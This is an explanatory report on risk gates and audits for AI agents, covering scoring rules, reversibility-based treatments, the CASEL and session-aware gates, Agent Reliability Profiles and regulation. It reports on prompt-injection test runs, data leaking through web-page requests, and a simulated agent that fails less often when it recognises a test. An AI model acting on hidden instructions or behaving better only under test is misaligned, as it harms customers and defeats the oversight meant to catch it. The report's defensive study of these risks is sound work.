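Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they rank levels without fixing the distance between them. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the retailer called the top level 10 instead of 5, the levels would stay in the same order, but the email would score 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 and overtake the notes at 27. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that people readily multiply numbers that stand for phrases like "high risk" and "moderate impact", though nobody would multiply the phrases themselves.

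*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines grids that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority, a method similar to the multiplied score. Typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and they sometimes give the smaller risk the higher priority. Suppose a grid rates an error chance above 5 percent as high and a loss above €500 as high, then gives medium priority to actions with one high rating and low priority to actions with none. A 6 percent chance of losing €100 (an expected loss of €6) gets medium priority, while a 4 percent chance of losing €400 (an expected loss of €16) gets low priority.

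Cox found that grids can do worse than random choice if frequent problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe. An agent that makes thousands of small edits and a few large payments probably fits that pattern. Redesigning the grid only partly solves this. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a three-by-three grid with three priority levels can meet Cox's consistency conditions in only one way. That version gives the lowest priority to anything in the lowest frequency band, however severe it is, so a gate that followed it would let through rare but catastrophic actions.

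Car makers had the same trouble with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers traditionally rated severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplied the ratings. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, describes two faults that both score 120. One threatens life, but inspection is excellent at catching it (10 × 6 × 2). Customers would barely notice the other, but inspection for it is poor or absent (2 × 6 × 10). In 2019, the US industry body, AIAG, and its German counterpart replaced the multiplied score with a lookup table (AIAG, 2019). The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection, so the first fault gets high priority and the second low. In Barsalou's simulation of 10,000 combinations of ratings, acting on the table's high and medium priorities took no more work than acting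 on every score of 100 or above.

The objection doesn't apply to expected loss, *p* × *c*, because a 4 percent chance is twice a 2 percent chance and €400 is four times €100. Estimates of either can be badly wrong, but the retailer can check them against what happens, which it can't do with a severity score of 3.

### Vetoes and weighted sums

Deployers can combine the measures without arithmetic by using the worst rating as the overall rating. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* describes a US federal standard under which a computer system gets separate risk levels for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest becomes the level for the whole system.

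The drawback is that one bad rating counts as much as three. An email announcing a sale (1, 5, 1) would get the same priority as a leaked medical file (5, 5, 5), because nobody can take either one back. If any rating of 4 or 5 triggers a review, 98 of the 125 possible combinations need one. Most real actions probably get low ratings, so the share that needs review would be smaller, but it can only grow as the retailer adds measures.

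Other schemes add ratings together. *AURA* (2025) uses a weighted sum, and also reports how unevenly the risk is spread across components, because a low average can hide one serious problem. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that many harmless tools can dominate a sum that has no cap. It assigns 0.5 points to a tool that only reads internal data and 5 to one that makes irreversible changes. Under a plain sum, a dozen read-only tools would score 6 points, more than a single tool that makes wire transfers.

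A weighted sum can also let an action through after it fails an essential check. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, works out when this happens. Each check returns 1 if it finds a problem and 0 if it doesn't, and the gate refuses the action once the weighted sum reaches a threshold. If each check is sometimes the only one to find a problem, the sum makes the same decisions as a rule that every check must pass only when:

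threshold ≤ smallest weight

One software vendor's introductory example combined three checks into a weighted score, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, so no single check could stop an action on its own. Zabolotnii tried those settings on constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed changes to files. The score let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked, while a rule requiring every check to pass let through none. With weights and a threshold chosen in hindsight, the score matched that rule in every case.

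The choice of rule mattered less on 124 new cases, which a model from another company wrote without seeing the checks. The strict rule and the tuned score let through the same 35 of 79 problem changes. Some of those were harmless placeholders or fell outside what the checks were meant to cover, but many were real problems that none of the checks detected, so no combining rule could have caught them.

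### Checks that fail together or change the action

Adding a second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checks each miss 20 percent of bad actions and fail independently, together they miss 4 percent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this assumption of independence on 1,119 labelled agent actions, using one set of fixed rules and four model judges. Any two judges protected only as well as 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, so two judges that each miss 20 percent would together miss between 10 and 15 percent. The fixed rules plus one judge protected about as well as two independent checks. A retailer that already has a model reviewing emails would therefore probably gain more from a fixed rule about unfamiliar addresses than from a second model. Yang didn't test the checks against attackers who adapt to them.

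The order of checks matters if one of them can alter the action. Suppose the agent misreads a price and proposes to buy 1,000 units at €9 each. The budget check passes the €9,000 purchase because the limit is €10,000. A second check then corrects the price to €18, so the purchase now costs €18,000, but the budget check has already passed it.

In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) recommends putting the corrected action through every check again. The retailer should also decide in advance which correction comes first. Besanson simulated one check that corrected prices and another that cut orders to fit the budget. Changing which check ran first changed the result in 86 of 243 test settings.

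### Letting reversibility choose the treatment

Zhang and colleagues give each measure a separate role in their gate, CASEL. Expected loss determines how much is at risk, and reversibility determines which treatments are available. The gate then chooses the available treatment with the lowest total cost:

cost of a treatment = (share of errors it leaves × *p* × *c*) + computing cost + cost of interrupting people

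The simulation always allowed a second check, but it allowed an isolated trial run only for reversible changes and human approval only for irreversible actions with serious consequences. The researchers assumed that 42 percent of errors remain after a second check, 15 percent after a trial run and 4 percent after approval. With their standard costs, three actions with the same 20 percent chance of being wrong each get a different treatment. Consequence runs from 0 to 1, and the lowest cost in each row is in bold.

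| Action | Consequence | Run at once | Second check | Trial run | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Overwrite delivery notes | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.04** | Unavailable |
| Pay an unfamiliar account | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Unavailable | **0.06** |

Zhang and colleagues compared CASEL with simpler gates on simulated tasks of 20 actions each. They counted a run as harmful if at least one failed action had a consequence of 0.45 or more. Every gate in the table below used the same amount of compute.

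| How the gate allocated scrutiny | Harmful runs | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 32.76% | None |
| By chance of error alone | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| By CASEL's cost formula | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| By *p* × *c* | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| By CASEL's formula, with second checks only | 15.53% | None |

The simple product did slightly better than CASEL at preventing harmful runs, but it sent 45 percent more actions to a person. Both gates used trial runs for reversible actions and approval for irreversible ones, and they differed only in how they decided which actions needed these checks. The product's success therefore isn't a reason to ignore reversibility.

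In the last row, the gate could order only second checks, the weakest of the three treatments. Checking every action took about twice as much computing and still left 15.47 percent of runs harmful. Most of the benefit of using reversibility therefore came from access to stronger treatments, whose strength the researchers assumed and didn't measure. When they halved the effectiveness of every treatment, CASEL's advantage over the gate that used only the chance of error shrank, with harmful-run rates of 21.0 percent for CASEL and 24.3 percent for that gate.

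The assumption about approval is the most doubtful. The simulated reviewers removed 96 percent of errors, while the testers in Anthropic's August trial refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If approval worked that badly in the payment example, the cost of approval in the formula would rise from 0.06 to 0.19. That is more than the 0.16 for paying at once, so the gate should require a second check instead. The right treatment therefore depends on how careful the retailer's own reviewers are.

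None of these treatments fully makes up for an unclear request. In another simulation, one in ten actions missed part of what the user intended. Letting the gate ask the user a question cut the share of harmful runs from 18.5 to 8.4 percent with the same amount of computing. This result depends on the assumption that an answer removes 95 percent of the misunderstanding.

### Replaying recorded runs

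Waghmare and Sufi tested several gates on 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, from two public test suites. One suite simulates customer service, and the other hides hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. The researchers counted the calls at which each gate would have required approval.

A hidden attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those to a particular action.

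| When the gate asks | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no request, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| For every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| By reversibility class, taking the session into account | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The session-aware gate tracks whether the agent has read any data. Once it has, the gate treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. This combines reversibility with exposure of third parties and with the agent's earlier actions. The gate held 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and made only nine more requests in harmless runs.

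The whole gain depended on treating web reading as possible disclosure. A web page's address can include data, so requesting the page can pass that data to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web reading as ordinary reading, the gate held 18 attack actions, the same number as the read/write rule. The result is good evidence for checking where "read-only" tools send data, but weaker evidence for the five reversibility classes.

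Reviewers may also approve an attack action when asked, and the records continue as if nobody had stepped in, so we can't tell from them how many attacks a reviewer would have stopped. The high-severity rule held far fewer attack actions for approval, but it made 43 percent fewer requests than the read/write rule, and reviewers may read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. To stop as many of these attacks as reviewers using the session-aware gate, reviewers using the high-severity rule would have to refuse more than three times as large a share of the attack actions they saw.

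### When small harms add up

A gate that judges one action at a time can miss a large total. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. A US military risk grid rates the first as medium risk and the second as high, but the first releases 52.5 pounds a week. The retailer would make the same mistake if it approved every small refund without keeping a total.

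Deployers can add expected losses across actions, even if the errors are related. Suppose a task has 20 actions, each with an expected loss of €2, and reviewing an action costs €3. The task's total expected loss is €40, but reviewing all 20 actions would cost €60. A large total is therefore not enough reason to review the small actions that make it up.

This helps explain why adding a running risk budget to CASEL surprisingly increased harmful runs. Zhang and colleagues' budget added up the estimated risk of each unreviewed action in a task and required more scrutiny once the total reached a limit. With the same amount of compute, the share of harmful runs rose from 7.02 to 11.82 percent. Once the limit was reached, the gate scrutinized whatever came late in the task, even if it was low-risk, which left less compute for checking dangerous actions elsewhere.

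Average total harm per task also rose with the budget, from 0.123 to 0.167. This is a better test of a budget than the count of harmful runs, which ignores small harms that add up. The budget halved the share of actions sent to a person, from 8.7 to 4.3 percent. For the same number of approvals, it did about as well as CASEL without a budget, so it may suit a deployer that has few reviewers but plenty of computing power.

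The budget also didn't reliably cap the harm. It could do so only if the gate never underestimated an action's risk, but the gate underestimated the risk of 54 percent of the actions that ran without scrutiny. With the tightest budget reported, actual harm from those actions exceeded the limit by 10 percent.

A running total is more useful if many actions could share one fault. Suppose the agent reorders 200 products, and there is a 1 percent chance that it has misread how the supplier lists pack sizes. If the mistake costs €20 per product, each order has an expected loss of 20 cents and the batch has one of €40. Having a person check one order would cost €3 and could reveal the fault in all 200. The total should trigger one review of the batch, preferably before the first order goes out.

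Actions that seem minor on their own can also be harmful in combination. An agent might tell a caller a customer's street in one conversation, her delivery hours in another and the date of her holiday in a third. A burglar could use the three answers to work out when her house will be empty. Labels on single tools miss such combinations, as *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) acknowledges about its own three risk tiers. Judging each step alone misses them too, according to *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026). Checking only the agent's final answer doesn't help either, because *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) shows that controlling errors there doesn't control errors earlier in the run. For example, a retailer can't tell from a correct summary of a customer's complaint whom the agent emailed while writing it.

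Adding up euros wouldn't reveal the burglary risk either, because none of the answers has a price. The gate would need a record of what the agent had already disclosed about each customer in any conversation. Waghmare and Sufi's session-aware gate keeps part of such a record, but in the replay it started each run with an empty one.

### Choosing a rule and testing it

Essential checks should work as vetoes, so that a good rating elsewhere can't cancel a failed one. For other actions, the evidence favours letting reversibility determine the available treatments and using *p* × *c* to decide whether one is justified. Under this approach, the email to an unfamiliar address waits for approval, while work on the delivery notes can go ahead with a fresh copy. Multiplying ratings is at best a rough way to sort a long list of possible faults, and a table that puts severity first is safer even for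 that.

These recommendations rest on simulations, constructed cases and replays, so a live trial could still overturn them. In such a trial, a deployer could randomly assign tasks to different rules while keeping the detectors and reviewers the same. Zabolotnii suggests recording review requests, completed reviews, harmful actions that got through, wrongly refused actions and delays. Waghmare and Sufi would also measure how many tasks the agent completes. The trial should measure how many errors each treatment catches, since CASEL's results depend on those figures. It should also follow up with customers and other outsiders, who may not know anything went wrong.

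Such a trial would be slow because serious harm is rare. If it occurred in 1 percent of tasks under one rule and 0.5 percent under another, the deployer would need about 4,700 tasks per rule for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 100 tasks a day across both rules, that would take roughly three months. Zabolotnii proposes planting a known fault in one of two copies of the same task. This would give an answer sooner, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

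## Can a deployer's own calibration be checked?

The retailer could tell a regulator that staff approve every email its agent drafts to an unfamiliar address. The regulator could confirm that the approval step exists, but it would need the retailer's logs to find out whether staff read the emails before approving them, or how many order histories went to strangers anyway. The retailer decides what those logs contain and who sees them.

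A deployer that sets its own thresholds gains from loose ones, and it usually holds the only evidence of how well they work. Outsiders can check its calibration record only if the record contains claims that a test could disprove and they can verify the result without relying on the deployer.

### A claim that a test could disprove

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for such claims. Hsu used to run the OCC, which supervises US national banks, and now works with MLCommons, a nonprofit that sponsors the project. The proposal is a working draft from September and has no field results.

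An Agent Reliability Profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular model version with its tools, login details, controls and owner. A vendor's product tests can be evidence but can't replace the Profile, because the same product is far riskier with access to live systems than in an isolated test. The deployer claims that its agent works reliably within four boundaries.

| Boundary | What the deployer states | What would disprove the claim |
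|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much the agent does before a person steps in | Logs show that people approve by reflex |
| Domain | The task, data, customers and country it works in | The agent carries on after leaving its domain |
| Actions | Which classes of action it may and may not take | Its permissions allow a class outside the permitted ones |
| Controls | The safeguards around it, such as approval steps and spending caps | A documented control is missing from the running system |

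Autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. In one example, a bank's coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes, but it may not merge or release them. The claim covers only internal software, so it would not be evidence about the same agent working on a customer-facing system.

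Some conditions are pass or fail. If an agent that drafts reports on suspected financial crime invents a fact during testing, it can't get a Profile, however good its other drafts are.

### Twelve classes of action

The boundary on actions uses twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard the action is to reverse and how much it could lead to.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up a transaction | Not applicable |
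| A2 Analyse | Calculate a score | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest which case to handle first | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Update a customer record | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
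| A9 Move funds | Release a bank transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Extends what the agent can do |

An auditor can check these classes against the permissions already recorded in a company's systems. If the agent's login details allow bank transfers, a claim that it can't move funds is false, even if it has never made a transfer.

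The classes are a weaker guide to which action needs review. The retailer's €40 refund would be A9 and emailing an order history to a stranger would be A7, so the refund would be rated as harder to reverse. Overwriting 3,000 delivery notes would be A5, which is labelled "reversible", even if the retailer has no backup. Hsu and colleagues add six modifiers, including the sensitivity of the data, the reversibility of the agent's actions and the range of people affected. These could correct the ranking, but the draft has no rule for weighing them against the class.

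### Where each entry came from, and when it lapses

Every important entry in a Profile shows its source. The deployer may have measured it, checked it against the running settings, taken it from a signed document or relied on a named owner's statement. If the deployer has no evidence for an entry, it marks the entry as absent. The Profile also has to show disagreements between sources, such as when a policy limits an agent to reading data but its login details also let it make changes.

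A Profile also has an expiry date, which is one month away in both of the draft's worked examples. Some changes void it sooner:

- a new domain or a more consequential class of action
- the loss of a critical control
- a new owner
- a new way for agents to delegate work to one another
- a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the behaviour the deployer tested

The last of these would have required Anthropic's security team to produce a new Profile for its incident-response agent when the team installed a newer model in November 2025. Smaller changes might need only a partial retest, but which ones is still an open question.

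Monthly renewal could overwhelm a company with thousands of agents. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. Hsu and colleagues suggest giving such a platform its own Profile, which limits what any agent built there can do. Each agent's Profile can then rely on the platform's, which saves a lot of work. But if one agent breaches the platform's limits, every Profile that depends on them is void.

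### Three levels of assurance and a separate benchmark

The form stays the same however strong the evidence is. What changes is who runs the tests, and therefore what the deployer may claim.

| Level | What happens | What the deployer may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | The deployer compiles its own documents and settings | "This is what we believe we have deployed" | Any test result |
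| 2, validated | The deployer tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions | Independence |
| 3, verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the same tests there | The same, on an outsider's evidence | Comparability with other companies' agents |
| Benchmark | An outside assessor runs the agent in a shared environment with hidden, changing scenarios | Results comparable with other institutions' | Extra assurance about behaviour in live use |

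The benchmark is separate because two banks' results are comparable only if both agents run under the same conditions, and those conditions can't match both banks' live systems.

A deployer can reach different levels for different boundaries, and the lowest becomes the headline:

headline level = lowest of (autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

Suppose an outside firm verifies the retailer's permissions and controls, and the retailer does its own testing of the domain, but its only evidence that staff review emails is its own policy. The headline level is then 1, because strong evidence about the software can't make up for weak evidence about the reviewers.

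Self-testing can still find honest mistakes, such as a control that someone documented but never switched on, but it does little when the deployer prefers not to find them. Level 3 is meant to address this, but the draft leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, which conflicts of interest disqualify one, and whether the evidence may leave the company. An assessor whom the retailer chooses, pays and can replace also has a reason to be lenient.

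### Testing whether approval is real

The draft's most useful idea for deployers outside finance is to classify human approval by how reviewers behave. At tier T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. If the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, even if the software requires approval each time.

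The evidence includes response times and refusal rates, which IMDA also advises organisations to track, as well as how often reviewers edit a proposal and whether the screen shows exactly what the action will affect. Suppose the retailer's staff approved 400 emails last month, typically spent two seconds on each and rejected none. That is barely enough time to read an address, let alone compare it with the customer's account.

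Most of these measures are ambiguous on their own. A low rejection rate may mean that the agent is good or that reviewers are inattentive, and a reviewer who took four minutes may have been doing something else. Staff who know they are being timed can also wait ten seconds before clicking.

Planted errors are harder to explain away because the right answer is known. In a test of approvals, the software blocks each planted error before it can take effect. If staff stop 19 of 20 planted emails to wrong addresses, their true detection rate is probably between 75 and nearly 100 percent. The retailer should plant some errors late in a shift, since the testers in Anthropic's trial refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

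No one has established how quick an approval must be to count as reflexive, or whether catching planted errors predicts how people handle unusual real cases. Hsu and colleagues list both among their research questions. They also want protections for workers, because an employer could use the results to punish individuals. A reviewer who fears punishment might reject anything doubtful, which would improve their score but make the agent less useful.

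At T3, the tester checks the handover by measuring whether the agent asks for help at the right moment, how long a person takes to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. A T4 agent with a tested way of stopping safely may be less dangerous than a T3 agent whose human backup is slow or distracted.

The project's first test is whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. Analysts in the pilot of SSVC, the decision-tree method for software vulnerabilities, barely agreed on effects on safety, which is a reason for caution. Under the plan, the project can also stop if Profiles prove too expensive or don't help anyone make decisions.

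### A calibration record for the retailer's emails

The retailer can use the same ideas without adopting the whole scheme. A short record for emails containing order histories might look like this, with invented figures.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The agent may send an order history unattended only to an address that has been on the customer's account for at least 30 days. Any other order history waits for staff approval. If nobody responds, the agent doesn't send it. |
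| Reason | Nobody can recall the email, and the customer bears most of the harm. A recently changed address may belong to someone who has taken over the account. |
| Evidence: measured | Staff compared a random sample of 3,000 unattended emails with account records and found none that had gone to the wrong person. Reviewers stopped 19 of 20 planted emails to wrong addresses. |
| Evidence: checked in the settings | The email tool enforces the 30-day rule. |
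| Evidence: absent | How long account thieves usually wait before they ask for data. |
| Assumed volume | 100,000 unattended emails a year |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Review date | 1 March 2027. If nobody renews the record by then, every order history needs approval. |
| Voiding changes | A new model, new instructions or a new email tool; wider permissions; a different procedure for changing an address; loss of the approval step or the log; volume more than a quarter above the assumption |

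The entry for missing evidence may be the most useful to a critic. The retailer chose 30 days without knowing whether thieves wait that long, and it recorded that gap. A consumer group with data on stolen accounts could argue for 60 days, or for a phone call to the customer whenever an address changes.

### What 3,000 clean checks can show

The sample of 3,000 emails sounds reassuring, but a run of successes can rule out only failure rates above a certain level. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, uses a standard formula for that level. With no failures in *n* checks, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is:

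highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3 divided by *n*. For 3,000 checks, it is about 0.1 percent, which would mean about 100 misdirected order histories among the retailer's 100,000 emails a year.

| Checks with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

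The true rate may be far lower, but the sample can't show by how much. At a minute each, 30,000 checks would take 500 hours. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16 percent, or 160 emails a year.

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent and representative. Twenty actions from one task aren't independent, because one early misunderstanding can spoil them all. Zhang and colleagues therefore used only one action from each simulated task when they tested a rule for setting the threshold in CASEL, their gate based on expected loss. The rule accepts a threshold only if:

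observed average loss + safety margin ≤ risk limit

safety margin = √(ln(*K*/*δ*) ÷ 2*n*)

Here *K* is the number of thresholds tried (20), *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails (10 percent), and *n* is the number of sampled actions that the gate would let run directly. Loss runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both whether an action failed and how much the failure mattered.

With records from 40,000 tasks, the rule couldn't certify any risk limit below 0.014. The true average loss at that setting was only 0.0035, but the safety margin added about 0.010. With 160,000 records, the rule reliably certified a limit of 0.009, because quadrupling the records halves the margin. The margin is wide partly because the formula allows for any pattern of losses, even though most losses are close to zero.

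A company whose agent completes 100 tasks a day would need 400 days to collect 40,000 such records. It would probably change the model in that time and then have to establish whether the old records still applied. Most companies therefore can't realistically certify a small risk from their own experience alone, which is another reason to prefer fixed limits that an auditor can test directly.

An average can also hide a small group of customers for whom the agent works badly. In one of deVadoss's simulations, the agent failed in 15 percent of cases for a group that made up 1 percent of the traffic, and in 2 percent for everyone else. An audit of 400 cases still had an 85 percent chance of certifying a failure rate below 5 percent overall. To have a good chance of certifying an acceptable rate for that group alone, the auditor would need 312 cases from it, which would take about 31,200 cases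 drawn at random from all traffic. The retailer could review far fewer cases by sampling customers with privacy requests directly, provided its records identify them and they receive enough emails.

### Who picks the cases and who marks them

More data doesn't help if the deployer controls what the data show. deVadoss studies this problem for a delegation contract, which fixes an agent's configuration, states a claimed failure rate for a declared mix of cases, and lapses on a set date or when monitoring raises an alarm. The results all come from formulas and simulations, so they show how the incentives work but don't estimate how many companies cheat.

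A deployer can improve its audit result by declaring a favourable mix of requests. The retailer might say that nearly all requests come from customers with long-standing addresses, and an auditor who sampled in that proportion would see few difficult cases. In deVadoss's simulation of 500 deployments, 421 had a true failure rate above the 5 percent limit. These had a 0.2 percent chance of passing if the deployers declared the real mix, and a 46 percent chance if they chose a mix to suit themselves.

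A large enough penalty for misstating the mix brought the chance back to about 0.2 percent. No finite penalty makes complete honesty the best choice in general, but a larger one reduces how much extra failure a deployer can profitably hide. Someone other than the deployer, such as the cloud company that hosts the agent, has to see the real traffic to apply the penalty.

An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. The proposed remedy is to audit real traffic. Before the period starts, the auditor randomly chooses which cases to examine and publishes an encrypted commitment to that choice, so nobody can read the list in advance and the auditor can't change it afterwards. In the simulation, an agent with a true failure rate of 6 percent failed 60 percent less often when it recognised a test. If it recognised every test, it had a 74 percent chance of being judged within the 5 percent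 limit. Auditing real traffic with the sealed choice cut that chance to 0.2 percent.

Neither remedy works if the deployer decides what counts as a failure. As deVadoss acknowledges, a deployer that judges the sampled outcomes can corrupt the audit, and the only solution is to have someone independent judge them.

The retailer's record has this weakness. Its staff compared the 3,000 emails with account records, but a thief who took over an account two months ago would look like the customer in those records. Suppose six of the emails followed a suspicious change of address, and staff counted them as correct because the records showed that the customer had requested the change. The record would then support an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate. If an independent judge counted all six as failures, the limit would be almost 0.4 percent, or nearly 400 emails a year.

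The retailer could let an outsider define "misdirected email" before anyone sees the sample. Customers have no reason to protect the retailer's score, so the outsider could then ask a random group of them whether they had requested the email, using contact details that predate any recent change.

A deployer that keeps retesting can also eventually pass by luck. In a simulation with 24 rounds of testing, about 30 percent of the versions submitted had a failure rate exactly at the limit and should have been refused. When every round used the same standard, 23 percent of deployers got at least one of those versions approved. Making the test stricter each round cut that to 1 percent, but then only 21 percent of acceptable versions passed. An auditor should ask how many earlier attempts failed, and a monthly Profile would need a rule for repeated testing.

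An auditor can also be too strict. If it counts only the agent's failures, withdrawing the agent will always look like an improvement, even when having staff do the work costs more than the failures it prevents. If the agent gets 20 percent of tasks wrong and staff get 1 percent wrong, giving a task to staff prevents 0.19 failures on average. If each failure costs €10, using staff is worthwhile only if it adds less than €1.90 to the cost of each task.

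### What authorities require

Regulators have long expected banks to test the models they use for lending and risk. But the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with the two other federal banking agencies, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, banks should use their general risk management to choose suitable controls for anything it doesn't cover. A fixed spending limit would usually be outside its scope too, because simple arithmetic and rule-based software don't count as models.

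The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Deployers of agents could borrow its practice of "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. For the retailer, that might be a data-protection officer who can suspend unattended emails without asking the head of customer service. The US agencies also plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026).

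On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, and industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. The framework places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. The checkpoint checks the agent's identity, its authority and the institution's risk limits, and keeps a log that reveals tampering. Companies have tried it in payments, wealth management and client services, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026).

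SAFR is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. SAFR can enforce a €500 limit, whereas a Profile would let an outsider see the limit and how well the deployer has tested it.

MAS issued its actual expectations on 7 October. *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies from 7 October 2027, and that institutions may phase them in. Institutions should assign clear responsibility for AI risks, manage them throughout a system's life, and cover AI supplied by other companies. They may tailor their approach to their own risks, so they still largely set their own definitions. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for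 Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what more it should say about agents.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. Deployers must assign that oversight to competent people and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties and the Act's right to an explanation will apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment from 2 December 2027. Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy. deVadoss adds that the Act's assessments have no stated confidence level or expiry date, although a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

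A retailer's customer-service agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, and the US and Singapore documents are for financial institutions, so none of these rules would require the retailer to let an outsider test its 30-day threshold. A business partner or insurer could still demand such a test in a contract.
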